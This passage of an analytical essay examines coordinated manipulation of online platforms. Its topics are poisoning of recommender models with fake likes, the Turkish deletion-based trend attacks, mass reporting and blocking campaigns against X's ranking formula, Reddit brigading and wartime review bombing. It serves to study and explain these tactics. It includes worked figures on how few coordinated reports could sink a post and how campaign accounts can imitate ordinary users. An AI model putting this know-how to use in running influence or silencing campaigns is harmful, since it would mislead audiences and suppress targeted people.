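Their influence depends on how well the model can distinguish campaign accounts from ordinary ones. Suppose users with a given history have seen 10,000 posts of a certain kind and liked 200 of them, a rate of 2%. A campaign adds 300 viewings, each with a like, which raises the combined rate to 500 in 10,300, or almost 5%. If the campaign accounts look like ordinary users, a model that fits these records well will predict about 5% for everyone in the group, the same change that raised the score from 0.03 to 0.045 in the earlier example. If the campaign accounts' histories contain only propaganda, the model can learn that only such accounts behave this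 way and keep its prediction for everyone else near 2%.

X's developers write in their comments on the August code that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people with similar behaviour. This limits careless campaigns, but a patient operator can imitate the people it wants to reach, for example by spending months liking recipes and match reports, and then use the same accounts when a war starts.

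Computer scientists have shown that recommenders are vulnerable to this kind of attack. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, repeatedly opened pairs of items together so that a site would recommend one to people who viewed the other. The attack worked on live services including YouTube and eBay. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, simulated fake users who rated carefully chosen items. When fake users made up 1% of the total, one attack got the target item recommended to 580 times as many real users in some scenarios. The ratio is so large partly because the item was recommended to very few users before the attack. The systems in both studies were much simpler than X's current model, so we can infer little from them about how many accounts an attack on X would need today.

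Nobody outside X can easily find out which interactions trained its timeline model. X's January 2026 release didn't reveal them or the period they covered, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted. The August release added the training code, but with synthetic data for experiments. Real records would expose users' private behaviour, so X has a good reason not to publish them. It could still say whether it deletes suspended accounts' records before each round of training, and how long it keeps using a model trained on them.

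### Trending lists

Unlike a personal feed, a trending list is supposed to show what many people have suddenly started talking about, so software looks for words or hashtags whose use is rising quickly. A steady topic with a million posts a day may not appear, while a new phrase can appear with far fewer. Campaigners need enough posts with the same phrase at the same time, but they don't need to know anything about individual viewers.

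*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) documents an unusually easy form of astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, that put phrases on Twitter's trends list in Turkey. Groups of accounts posted the chosen phrase together with random words, all within a few minutes, and then deleted the posts. Twitter's trend software counted the posts when they appeared but ignored the deletions, so the phrase stayed on the list. The accounts' profiles showed no trace of the deleted posts.

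The researchers searched an archive of about 1% of public tweets from 2015 to 2019 for this pattern of posting and deletion. They found more than 19,000 fake trends and over 108,000 accounts that had promoted them. The attacks produced at least 47% of the top five daily trends in Turkey and at least 20% of the top ten worldwide. These figures are minimums because a 1% sample misses many attacks. People used the fake trends to advertise gambling sites, attack politicians and refugees, and occasionally propose marriage, so the attacks were as much a service for hire as a political tool.

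Many of the accounts belonged to real people whose logins the attackers had obtained. The owners kept using their accounts normally and may never have noticed a post that existed for a few seconds. Suspending such an account punishes the victim, so the attack is harder to stop than one that uses only fake accounts.

During India's 2019 general election, political supporters willingly took part in campaigns to make hashtags trend on Twitter. For *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined 600 WhatsApp groups that supported the governing Bharatiya Janata Party. They found 75 campaigns by looking for messages that named a hashtag and supplied a list of prewritten tweets. After comparing these messages with activity on Twitter, they concluded that the campaigns had produced hundreds of nationwide trends during the election.

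The organisers chose the wording and timing, but members decided whether to take part, and most seem to have been real supporters. Wartime volunteer groups work in much the same way, so this case is probably a better model for them than the Turkish bots.

*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) identified over 212,000 accounts used in the deletion attacks. Twitter had purged them en masse six times since June 2018, but each time the attackers quickly brought in replacements, which they or somebody else had created years earlier. The purges made the attacks harder but didn't fix the weakness that made them work.

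Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, estimated how many extra tweets a hashtag gets from appearing on the trending list. This is hard to measure because a hashtag that trends was already growing. They used the Indian and Turkish campaigns, where they had some information about the push before a hashtag trended, to separate the effect of the list from that of people seeing the hashtag in their own networks. The list brought in a modest number of additional tweets. It was most useful to new and less popular users, who found topics they would not have seen through the accounts they followed. A campaign can evidently make a hashtag trend much more reliably than it can get the public to join in.

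### Romania's 2024 presidential election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had criticised NATO and Western support for Ukraine, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him in single digits. He had reported no campaign spending and was extremely visible on TikTok. On 6 December, two days before the planned run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing manipulation of voters, opaque use of digital technology and undeclared funding.

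The official allegations come mainly from intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified on 4 December. The domestic intelligence service described around 25,000 TikTok accounts linked to Georgescu's campaign that became very active about two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 but had done very little before those two weeks. The service said that one TikTok user had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu. Influencers also received money to describe an ideal president without naming anyone, and comments under their posts named Georgescu. The documents compared the methods with Russian operations elsewhere and suggested that a state was involved, but included no technical evidence tying the accounts to Moscow.

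The officials also alleged that TikTok had given Georgescu an advantage by failing to label his videos as political. TikTok denied treating his account differently from those of other candidates.

TikTok's findings overlap only partly with the officials' account. In December 2024 it announced that it had removed a network of about 27,000 accounts, which used a seller of fake engagement to post comments supporting Georgescu and AUR, a far-right party. It had also removed several smaller networks, some of which promoted other candidates. But TikTok later told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign, according to correspondence that the US House Judiciary Committee published in February 2026. TikTok's statements don't support treating the two networks as the same, although their totals are similar.

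TikTok has reason to play down the failure, and the Romanian authorities had reason to justify a drastic decision. Neither has released the data outsiders would need to settle the matter, such as a list of the accounts or a record of how often TikTok recommended the videos.

In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax inspectors had traced the money for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream governing party with its own presidential candidate. The party's contractor said it had ordered a neutral campaign about voting. Somebody may have hijacked the hashtag, or the commenters may simply have recognised their candidate in a vague script. In either case, a domestic party had paid for much of what officials first presented as signs of foreign interference.

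In December 2024, the European Commission opened formal proceedings into how TikTok had managed risks to Romania's election, including manipulation of its recommender. Before the repeat election in May 2025, the campaign group Global Witness created new TikTok accounts in Romania and viewed a balanced selection of political content with them. The feed then showed the accounts nearly three times as much far-right material as other political material. TikTok called the method unscientific. The test covered only a few accounts, and it can't show whether the imbalance came from manipulation or from the recommender having correctly learned that many Romanians liked such videos.

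There is good evidence that people paid for and coordinated engagement in favour of Georgescu, and his videos clearly reached a very large audience. It is unknown how much of that audience came from the campaign rather than real enthusiasm, or how many votes the campaign changed. He may have been popular on TikTok simply because people liked what he said. Any claim that bots won him the first round depends on these unknowns, unlike the court's concern about secret funding.

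### Tests with purchased engagement

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by buying the engagement themselves, because they then know which likes and comments are fake, when they ordered them and how many should arrive. NATO StratCom COE, which ran the test of comments on advertisements, has done this repeatedly since 2019.

In its 2020 test, the centre spent €300 with three Russian sellers and received 1,150 comments, 9,690 likes, 3,726 shares and 323,202 views on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. Over 98% of the engagement remained after four weeks. TikTok did especially badly and seemed to have almost no defence, but in the advertisement test it ended up showing none of the purchased comments. The type of engagement purchased and its placement differed between the two tests, so they don't show a clear trend. Still, TikTok's result suggests that a platform can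 get much better at countering purchased engagement within a few years.

These experiments measure whether fake engagement stays on a post, not whether it leads more people to see the post. A platform could leave a fake like in the public count but exclude it from ranking, so the like would mislead visitors without raising the post in feeds. Or the platform might remove the like after three days, when it had already helped the post through its first two hours. The second case is much better for a campaign during a fast-moving crisis, even though the seller would do worse in a test of whether likes last.

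A better experiment would publish many similar posts, buy likes for a random half, and compare how many strangers saw the posts in each group. X, Meta and TikTok could easily do this internally. Outsiders can attempt it on platforms that display view counts, if they can subtract the views from the accounts that supplied the likes.

### Whether the campaigns work

When people say coordinated engagement works, they may mean that it inflates a count, that more people see the message, or that people change their minds; the evidence is strongest for the first and weakest for the last.

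Inflating a count is easy. Both the NATO purchases and the Turkish trend attacks did so, and the Turkish attacks also won prominent places on a public trends list.

Inflated counts can bring in some real engagement, because people react to what others appear to think. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some new comments on a news site a single positive vote. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote for them, and their final ratings were 25% higher on average. The experiment covered more than 100,000 comments on one site, where readers could see the score. It measured ratings, not how many people read each comment. On X, real likes gained this way come from accounts with ordinary histories, whose likes are the most likely to change predictions for ordinary viewers.

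The study by Schlessinger and colleagues provides the strongest evidence above of wider exposure, although it counted new tweets rather than views. The effect it found was modest, which suggests that not everything on a trending list reaches the whole country. X's code shows how exposure could grow, but not how much it grew in any real campaign.

Studies of whether these campaigns change opinions have mostly found little effect. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of about 1,500 Americans with the posts that appeared in their Twitter timelines before the 2016 election. One percent of users, mainly strong Republicans, accounted for 70% of the exposure. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. In *Assessing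 the Russian Internet Research Agency's Impact on the Political Attitudes and Behaviors of American Twitter Users in Late 2017*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2020) followed 1,239 partisans and also found no substantial effect from interacting with the Russian accounts. The people who interacted with them already held strong views.

Both studies concern the same operation, in a country where most people had a settled party loyalty. Opinions about an unfamiliar war or an unknown candidate might move more easily. Neither study had the statistical power to rule out a shift of a fraction of a percent, which could still decide a close election.

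*X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, published in Nature. Turning on the "For You" algorithm shifted opinions in a more conservative direction, and the change persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. This result makes it more plausible that someone who controlled a large part of what the feed displayed could influence politics. But the experiment compared two ways of arranging everything a person saw over several weeks, while a typical campaign changes the position of a few posts. No study here followed a single campaign from purchased or coordinated engagement, through the additional views it caused, to a change in what those viewers believed.

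## How mass reporting and blocking suppress accounts

A campaign can spread its own posts with likes and replies, but to silence an opponent it needs negative reactions such as complaints, blocks and mutes. Complaints can lead a platform to remove a post or suspend its author. All three can also lead a ranking system to show the author's posts to fewer people, and the author may notice only a fall in views.

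### False complaints and removals

In early 2022, Meta removed a network of about 200 accounts, run from Russia, that had accused people of hate speech, bullying and using false identities. Most of the targets were in Ukraine and Russia, and a few were in Israel, the United States and Poland. According to Meta, the network filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against its targets, and its activity increased in mid-February, just before the invasion of Ukraine. The network coordinated in a Facebook Group, ostensibly about cooking, that had only about 50 members when Meta took it down in March (Euronews, 2022).

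Even if all 200 accounts took part, they would have to file an average of ten complaints each to reach 2,000 against one person. This repetition is fairly easy to spot, and Meta's automated systems caught many of the accounts. A volunteer channel with 100,000 followers could produce the same total if 2% of them filed one complaint each, which would look much more like ordinary public anger.

In the largest of Meta's cases, which was unrelated to any war, about 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages in Indonesia worked together to file false complaints, mostly against people in the Wahhabi Muslim community (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022, *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report*). Members replaced letters with numbers in posts about their targets to make the posts harder to find. Some also created fake accounts that copied real people, then used the copies to report the real people for impersonation.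 A reviewer of such a complaint sees two similar profiles and has to work out which came first.

The Vietnamese network that Meta removed in 2021 filed complaints on a similar scale to the Russian network, but Gleicher didn't give the number of accounts. A later operation in Bolivia combined mass reporting with fake accounts that praised the government. In *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022*, Nimmo and Gleicher (2023) linked it to the Bolivian government, the ruling party, and people who claimed to belong to a group called "digital warriors". The best-known cases are several years old, partly because Meta's recent threat reports no longer list mass reporting separately.

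Meta's accounts of these cases don't give the number of targets who lost a post or an account, so we can't tell how often the tactic worked. But it's easy to see why a group would file a thousand complaints instead of one. Suppose that a reviewer wrongly upholds a false complaint 1% of the time, and that each complaint gets a separate review. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 complaints is then

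1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In practice, reviews are not independent of each other, and a platform can protect people by merging complaints about the same post into one case. Attackers can respond by reporting different posts or accusing the same person of different offences. The Indonesian network's complaints covered hate speech, impersonation, terrorism and bullying, which may have given it several chances to succeed against each target.

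### The disputed Twitter vulnerability

On 1 April 2023, shortly after Twitter published part of its recommendation code, the Argentine developer Federico Andres Lois warned on the code-hosting site GitHub that the code allowed "coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse", according to Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE* (2023). The problem soon entered the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2023-29218.

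The entry in NVD, a US government database of security flaws, describes an attack in which many Twitter accounts coordinate to unfollow, mute, block and report a target to lower its reputation score. NVD classed this as a denial of service, which normally means knocking a website or program offline. Here, the target would lose its audience. NVD's first assessment, on 11 April, was that the attack took little skill and no special access.

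Twitter replied that letting people react in these ways, and letting the reactions affect ranking, was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". On 2 June MITRE added the reply and marked the entry as disputed.

Both sides may be right. Twitter needed some way to learn what people disliked, and the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it let users improve their own feeds. Lois was concerned with how those reactions affected everyone else's feed. The purpose of a block is fulfilled once the account is hidden from the person who blocked it. If blocks also make the account less visible to strangers, an organised group can use them against people it dislikes, and in Lois's view the target had no recourse.

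NVD also states that attackers exploited the flaw in March and April 2023, but there is little public evidence of this. CyberScoop could not establish who had submitted the entry (*Twitter's recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds*, 2023). On the day of Lois's warning, a Twitter user called "el gato malo" wrote that botnets and activists were suppressing accounts this way, and suggested counting only blocks, mutes and reports from accounts with a blue check. Elon Musk offered a million-dollar bounty if the people behind the botnets were convicted. Neither the entry nor this exchange gives the number of accounts attacked or compares their reach before and after. Twitter's reply confirms that negative reactions affected ranking, but not by how much.

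It is also unclear which reputation score the entry means. The obvious candidate is Tweepcred, which X describes in its older code as a PageRank algorithm for calculating a user's reputation. PageRank, which Google's founders developed for ranking web pages, gives an account a high score if other high-scoring accounts link to it. In its standard form, the score of account *a* is

R(a) = (1 − d)/N + d × [R(b₁)/L(b₁) + R(b₂)/L(b₂) + …]

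Here N is the number of accounts, d is a constant (often 0.85), and b₁, b₂ and so on are the accounts that link to *a*. Each of these accounts divides its score equally among the L accounts it links to.

If the links are follows, unfollowing someone removes one term from the sum. A new fake account has a tiny score, so the target loses almost nothing when it unfollows, and an account that never followed the target has no link to remove. Mutes and reports don't appear in the formula. Plain PageRank is therefore a poor explanation for the attack NVD describes. Either Twitter adjusted the score in some other way, or most of the harm came from the predicted negative reactions it used to rank posts.

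### Negative reactions in X's current feed

X's ranking formula gives negative weights to its predictions of four unwelcome reactions. The 2023 figures below come from *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge, 2026), the August 2026 figures from Antipov, and the early December figures from Mick. In 2023, a single weight covered the first three reactions.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
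| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −74 | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −74 | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The report weight of 234 and the like weight of 0.5 also apply to predictions, not counts, so their ratio does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers say that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. For a typical post, the predicted reports therefore subtract less than half of what the predicted likes add.

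The earlier example of a post with a score of 0.03 shows how this works. It had a 2% chance of a like. If a report is a thousand times less likely, its probability is 0.002%, and the score falls to

0.03 − (234 × 0.00002) ≈ 0.025

This loss is modest, but if the model predicts ten times as many reports, the deduction rises to about 0.047 and the score becomes negative. X then compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero, as JOPR explains, which puts the post below every post whose score was positive before this step. This post's score turns negative when the model predicts more than one report per 7,800 viewers.

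Because reports are so rare, a campaign might need only a few to change the prediction. Suppose people have seen posts of a certain kind 50,000 times and reported them once. If ten campaigners see and report such a post, the rate rises from 0.002% to 0.022%, which is more than enough to make the example score negative. In the same calculation for likes, it took 300 extra viewings to raise the score by half. As with likes, though, the effect on ordinary viewers would be smaller if the model could distinguish the campaigners' accounts from theirs.

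As another protection, X counts a negative reaction in ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home feed, according to its developers. A group that shares a link in a chat, opens the post directly and reports it should therefore have little effect on ranking. Members could try to get around the rule by following the target and waiting for its posts to appear in their feeds, but this takes longer and leaves more evidence of coordination.

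The safeguards apply to the ranking formula, but reports may have other effects. X runs a separate system that labels posts and accounts for problems such as spam or abuse and applies stricter rules to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. One of its spam classifiers is set to catch more spam, which also produces more false alarms. A post it wrongly labels can still reach the author's followers but disappear from everyone else's recommendations. JOPR found nothing in the code that rules out an effect of coordinated reports on moderation or training, but it also found no evidence of one.

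X seems to have dropped the reputation score from its main ranking formula but kept something like it elsewhere. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) found that X exempts accounts marked "high_page_rank_v2" from a check for coordinated reply spam, along with accounts that have a grey badge, which X gives to governments and international organisations. The marker's name suggests that X still calculates a PageRank-type score, but it is unclear whether blocks or reports can lower it. X also withheld the instructions for the language model that looks for this spam, saying that publishing them would make the system easier to game.

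This is a reasonable concern, but it leaves people unable to check why their reach has fallen. X has begun to address the "without recourse" part of Lois's complaint with a tool called Under the Hood, which lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their visibility over the past month. The first trial covered randomly selected accounts at least a year old. A target could learn that X had labelled a post as spam, but probably not whether a group of strangers had prompted the label.

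### Brigading

A group can also silence someone without any decision by the platform. In 2022 Meta removed about 300 accounts in India that called on others to harass activists, comedians and actors whose posts they considered offensive to Hindus. Members had filled the comments under those posts with abuse. Some targets hid or deleted their posts, and the attackers celebrated a "successful raid", according to Nimmo and colleagues. An anti-vaccination network in Italy and France, which Meta removed in 2021, used mass comments against doctors, journalists and elected officials.

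Reddit is a better place to study this than Facebook because its communities are public and often link to one another. *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1.8 billion comments from January 2014 to April 2017. The study collected 137,113 cases in which a post in one community linked to a post in another, and looked for signs that members of the first community had followed the link and commented.

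Some members of the linking community would have commented on the linked posts anyway. The researchers therefore paired each linked post with a similar unlinked post from the same community and about the same time. They compared these members' comments in the 12 hours before and after the link appeared. Comments rose 8.8-fold on the linked posts and 1.6-fold on the others. The researchers counted any link followed by an increase of more than 1.6-fold as a mobilisation, which gave 22,075 cases.

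To find hostile mobilisations, Kumar and colleagues paid workers to label about a thousand pairs of posts, then trained a classifier to label the rest. It identified 1,809. The data covered 36,000 communities. Fewer than 1% of those that posted links, or at most about 360, started 74% of the hostile mobilisations, and fewer than 0.1% started 38%.

Very active members usually posted the link, but less active members did most of the attacking, and they tended to single out a few people. Afterwards, the attackers commented more in the defenders' community and the defenders commented less, so a raid could change who took part there long after the argument ended. Defenders who argued back were more likely to stay, which goes against the usual advice to ignore trolls. This is only a correlation, and the people who fought back may already have been more committed.

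The classifier was right about 80% of the time, so the list of hostile cases probably contains a fair number of mistakes. The study measured comments rather than votes and ended well before the full-scale war in Ukraine. A crisis can create new communities or turn a quiet one into a source of raids, so a list of past offenders may be less useful in the first week of a war than in an ordinary month.

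*Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) built on this work by mapping conflicts between communities, and the researchers also expected a few communities to be central. Reddit's current count of revoked votes is less helpful here because it doesn't show how many came from one community raiding another.

### False complaints as training labels

A false complaint can keep doing harm after the platform closes the case, because the outcome may become a label, the answer a moderation classifier is trained to give for that example. Meta's reviewers assess a complaint before it can become a label, while Gmail's filters learn directly from the user's click.

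Suppose reviewers have examined 40 posts that name a newly formed militia and found that four broke the rules. A classifier trained on these decisions would have some reason to treat the name as a mild warning sign, since 10% of the posts containing it were violations. A campaign then gets reviewers to remove 20 more posts that name the militia, all of them harmless. The share of posts labeled as violations rises to 24 in 60, or 40%, and the classifier may start to flag news reports about the militia.

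Now suppose that 15 of the 20 authors appeal and get their posts back. If the platform also corrects the labels in its training data, the rate falls to 9 in 60, or 15%. If it only restores the posts, the rate stays at 40%, and the next version of the classifier will be trained on the original mistakes.

These mistakes could also lead to more mistakes, because Reddit trains its harassment filter partly on content its own tools have removed. One tool's wrong removal can therefore become a training example for another. People who don't know that a filter has hidden their post are unlikely to appeal, and without an appeal the platform has no reason to correct the label.

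In a feed like X's, the model learns to predict whether someone will report a post, not whether the post breaks a rule. A dishonest report is therefore an accurate label, because the person did report the post. Even if a moderator rejects the complaint, the report can still skew the model's predictions for ordinary viewers unless X removes the record or the model can distinguish the person who filed it from those viewers.

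All of this is an inference from how the companies describe their systems. The takedown reports above do not trace a false complaint to a change in a trained model. Meta could measure the effect by training two versions of a classifier, one with the decisions that followed a known network's complaints and one without them, and comparing what they remove.

Meta's investigators first study and remove mass-reporting networks by hand, partly to avoid punishing innocent users, and later use the tactics they find to improve automated detection. False complaints can then serve as training examples for recognising similar ones.

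## How review campaigns distort ratings in wartime

Complaints and blocks affect ranking out of public view, but a star rating usually counts toward a public average. Activists turned to Google Maps in February 2022 because a review can also carry a message. The best measurements of that campaign come from Moreno and colleagues, who collected reviews and forum posts while the platforms were still deleting them.

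### The 2022 campaign in numbers

The researchers wrote software that searched Google Maps for places in Russia and checked for new reviews every two hours. It gathered about 2.2 million reviews of 122,826 places, dating back to January 2020. To find reviews about the war, they gave points to words connected with war or violence and flagged reviews that reached a minimum score. On Google Maps, 99% of the flagged reviews were about the war, but the method missed about 14% of the war reviews.

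The software found nearly 200 war-related reviews in the busiest week, the first week of March 2022. That seems very few for a call that people had reposted more than 27,000 times by October. It is also few compared with ordinary traffic, which averaged nearly 20,000 reviews a week in the collection before the invasion.

But the software only started on 4 March. Google had announced its block on new reviews the day before, according to Daily Sabah's *Google Maps, Tripadvisor nix reviews in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus* (2022). The software could still collect older reviews, but not those Google had already deleted, so the peak of 200 counts only the reviews that survived the first few days of removals. Only Google could determine whether the full campaign was slightly larger or many times larger.

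The surviving war reviews covered 108 of the 8,660 towns in the data, with 37% of the reviews in Moscow and 15% in St Petersburg. They made up 0.6% of all reviews in Belgorod, near the Ukrainian border, but only 0.06% in St Petersburg. Shares this small can hardly have changed a whole town's ratings, though the rating of a café with few reviews might have fallen sharply. The researchers analysed the text of the reviews but didn't report their star ratings, so we don't know whether any business's average changed. Google Maps also doesn't show how many people read a review, so nobody has measured how many Russians the messages reached.

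Moreno and colleagues found eight messages that were each copied more than ten times in Google Maps reviews, for a total of 188 copies. One, about the killing of civilians in Mariupol, appeared in 52 reviews. Another, posted at 22 places, spread a rumour that Ukraine was about to strike Belgorod, so people on both sides posted copied text.

In almost every case, a single user had posted the same message at many places. The 188 copies may therefore come from only a few more than eight people, which is closer to persistent spamming than to a campaign with many accounts. The wider campaign could still have been large and coordinated, because a search for duplicates would miss anyone who answered the call in their own words. Quartz reported that Twitter users were also sharing ready-made texts in Russian, and Google may have deleted copies of those first because they were the easiest to find.

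An earlier version of the study also covered VK, Russia's largest social network, where Moreno and colleagues found a very different pattern. Across nearly four million posts in the most popular communities, 28 war-related messages appeared 399 times. Most leaned against the war, and each account typically posted only one, which looks much more like many people repeating a slogan.

### What a hundred one-star reviews do

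Suppose a restaurant has 400 reviews that average 4.5 stars, and a campaign adds 100 one-star reviews. The new average is

(400 × 4.5 + 100 × 1) / 500 = 1,900 / 500 = 3.8

A review campaign lowers a place's average rating by the campaign's share of all reviews multiplied by the gap between the old average and the campaign's rating. If a place has 400 reviews averaging 4.5 stars and a campaign adds 100 one-star reviews, the average falls by 0.2 × 3.5, or 0.7 stars, to 3.8. With the same starting average, those 100 reviews would lower the rating to 2.0 for a place with 40 earlier reviews and to about 4.4 for a place with 4,000.

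Five-star campaigns change a well-liked business's average much less, because it is already close to five. A hundred five-star reviews would raise the restaurant's average only from 4.5 to 4.6. The 2022 call recommended five stars for privately owned businesses, so people who followed it exactly probably changed averages little, even where many of them posted.

A one-star campaign is also hard to undo because a good average is already close to the five-star maximum. To get from 3.8 back to 4.5, the restaurant's supporters would have to add 700 five-star reviews, seven for each hostile one. When players rated down the video game *The Last of Us Part II* for ideological reasons, other users responded with a burst of ratings meant to offset the first (Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo, 2021, *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*). If both sides keep going, the average may end up about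 right, but only by accident, since most of the ratings no longer reflect the game's quality. The median, which is the middle rating when all are sorted, would be less affected by either side.

Lower ratings can cost money. Rutgers' *Not All “Review Bombing” Is Bad for Business* cites an estimate that one extra star on Yelp, an American review site, raises an independent restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%. If a drop in rating has the same effect in reverse, losing 0.7 stars would cut revenue by 3.5% to about 6%. The estimate does not fit Moscow in 2022, when restaurants had larger problems, but in a calmer place a loss of that size could take most of a small business's profit for the year.

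### Closures, forums and alerts

Google's block quickly stopped nearly all new reviews. By May 2022, the researchers' software was finding eight a day across all its Russian locations, down from an average of roughly 2,800 before the invasion. Existing reviews about the war typically disappeared within 50 days, while others usually stayed up until the study ended. Eighteen war-related reviews got past Google's moderation.

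On 15 March, Google Maps also lost a very large number of reviews unrelated to the war. Moreno and colleagues looked for a connection in the reviews' content, location and date, and found none. Google may have been clearing out something else that day, or its filters may have deleted far more than intended.

Tripadvisor sent discussion of the war to its travel forums, and its chief executive, Steve Kaufer, announced threads where people in Ukraine could share what was happening. The forums attracted 57 to 73 new posters a week in the first three weeks, up from 10 to 25 in a typical week before. Moreno and colleagues report a nearly hundredfold rise in posts on these forums, but elsewhere they call the increase slight, so the larger figure may describe a brief peak.

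The forums helped refugees find free buses and places to stay, but were much less useful for the activists' original purpose. A Muscovite looking for somewhere to eat might come across a review about the war, but would have little reason to open a travel forum about Ukraine. Tripadvisor also removed 14 posts because they weren't in English. Moderation was fairly fast. In the two months when the researchers checked every hour, half of the individual posts that moderators removed were gone within about 39 hours.

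When Yelp's software detects an unusual spike in activity on a business's page, staff may temporarily stop new posts there and put up a public alert reminding visitors that reviews must come from first-hand experience. Yelp says it placed more than 1,190 Unusual Activity Alerts on American pages in 2025, and another 266 for businesses involved in accusations of discrimination. It removed over 80,000 reviews in connection with these alerts, or about 55 per alert.

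Yelp placed 58% more alerts in 2025 than in 2024, when it placed 920 and removed more than 56,900 reviews. Three quarters of the 2025 alerts followed viral posts on social media. Yelp's totals combine anger about wars with anger about everyday complaints such as rude service, so they show more about how the tool works than about how often crises trigger it.

An alert has an advantage over silent deletion because it lets readers know that something unusual is happening. Gazetteer SF reported that Google shows no such alerts. Freezing one page also does far less harm to ordinary reviewers than blocking reviews in three countries. But Yelp's approach depends on a spike, and the 2022 call was for each person to choose any business in Russia. Two or three reviews at each of a thousand restaurants would not look unusual on any single page. Google could have searched reviews for certain words instead,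 as Moreno and colleagues did, but a word list takes time to build and test. I think a broad block was defensible for the first few days but much harder to defend by May.

Moderation of individual pages can go wrong even when it is careful. Will Payne, a geographer at Rutgers University, studied how Yelp handled political controversies between 2004 and 2021 and examined two pizzerias in detail. One was Comet Ping Pong in Washington, D.C., the target of the false "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory in 2016. Most of the reviewers who attacked it gave locations on the West Coast. Yelp removed 283 reviews of the restaurant, including 229 one-star reviews.

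The other restaurant, Pi Pizzeria in St Louis, faced a backlash in 2017 after its owner supported the Black Lives Matter movement. Reviewers there were mostly local and evenly divided. Yelp removed 588 reviews, most of which supported the owner. According to Rutgers, these positive reviews averaged close to the restaurant's four-star average among approved reviews. Removing them did little to protect the rating, but it silenced customers who wanted to thank the owner.

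Payne relied on locations that reviewers had entered themselves, which could be false or out of date. Even so, distance seems useful for judging reviews, because people who live near a pizzeria are more likely to have eaten there than people 2,000 miles away. In 2022 it would have cast doubt on nearly every review of a Russian café written from abroad.

### Ratings as pressure

The reviewers of 2022 mostly wanted to reach readers, but people have also used ratings to threaten the company or person behind a product. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, pro-Palestinian activists accused Facebook of censoring Palestinians and organised one-star reviews of its app. Facebook classed the campaign as a "severity 1" problem, just below a full outage, according to Engadget's *Pro-Palestinian activists tank Facebook app ratings to protest alleged censorship*. Facebook asked Apple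 to remove the reviews, and Apple refused.

On Google Play, Facebook's rating fell from 4.1 to 2.4 in about a month. The drop on Apple's store is less certain. Al-Arshani (2021), in *Apple refused to remove negative ratings for the Facebook app*, reported a fall from more than four stars to 2.3, but iPhone in Canada's *Pro-Palestinian Activists Leaving One-Star Facebook App Reviews En Masse* put the starting rating at only 2.7. If the lower figure is right, the drop was fairly small.

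The app's score on Google Play fell too far to be a simple average of all its ratings. By June the app had more than 117 million ratings there, so lowering a simple average from 4.1 to 2.4 would have taken more than 60 million new one-star ratings, while news outlets reported thousands. Google Play must have given recent ratings much more weight, or calculated the displayed score from only some of the ratings. Favoring recent ratings makes sense for software, which changes with every update, but it means a campaign only has to outnumber recent raters.

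The activists also overestimated what they could achieve. A widely shared post claimed that Google would delete the app once its rating reached one star. Google told AAP FactCheck that ratings play no part in such decisions (*A one-star rating won't get Facebook unfriended by Google*, 2021). Facebook's share price rose by more than 5% between 17 May and 10 June. Facebook pays AAP FactCheck for fact-checking, but the share price can be verified independently.

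I find this case harder to call a distortion than the restaurant reviews. Users who rated Facebook badly after it removed their posts were judging the product on experience. Others had probably had no posts removed and joined out of solidarity. Apple had no practical way to tell the two groups apart, so leaving the reviews up was reasonable.

A much smaller campaign against the novelist Elizabeth Gilbert may have had a much larger effect. In June 2023 her publisher listed *The Snow Forest*, a novel about people who withdraw into the Siberian wilderness to resist the Soviet government. Over the following weekend more than 500 people gave it one star on Goodreads, Amazon's book-review site, and nearly a third of them also wrote reviews, according to Publishers Weekly. Many objected to any new book set in Russia while Russia was attacking Ukraine. On 12 June Gilbert withdrew the novel from its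 planned publication in February 2024.

Nobody who rated Gilbert's novel could have read it, because not even advance copies were out. If we treat all the one-star raters as one campaign, the coordinated share of ratings was close to 100%. The score was worthless as evidence about the novel, but it was quite good evidence of how some Ukrainians felt about it. Gilbert said she was responding to their anger and pain, but she referred to messages from readers, so it is unclear how much the ratings influenced her.

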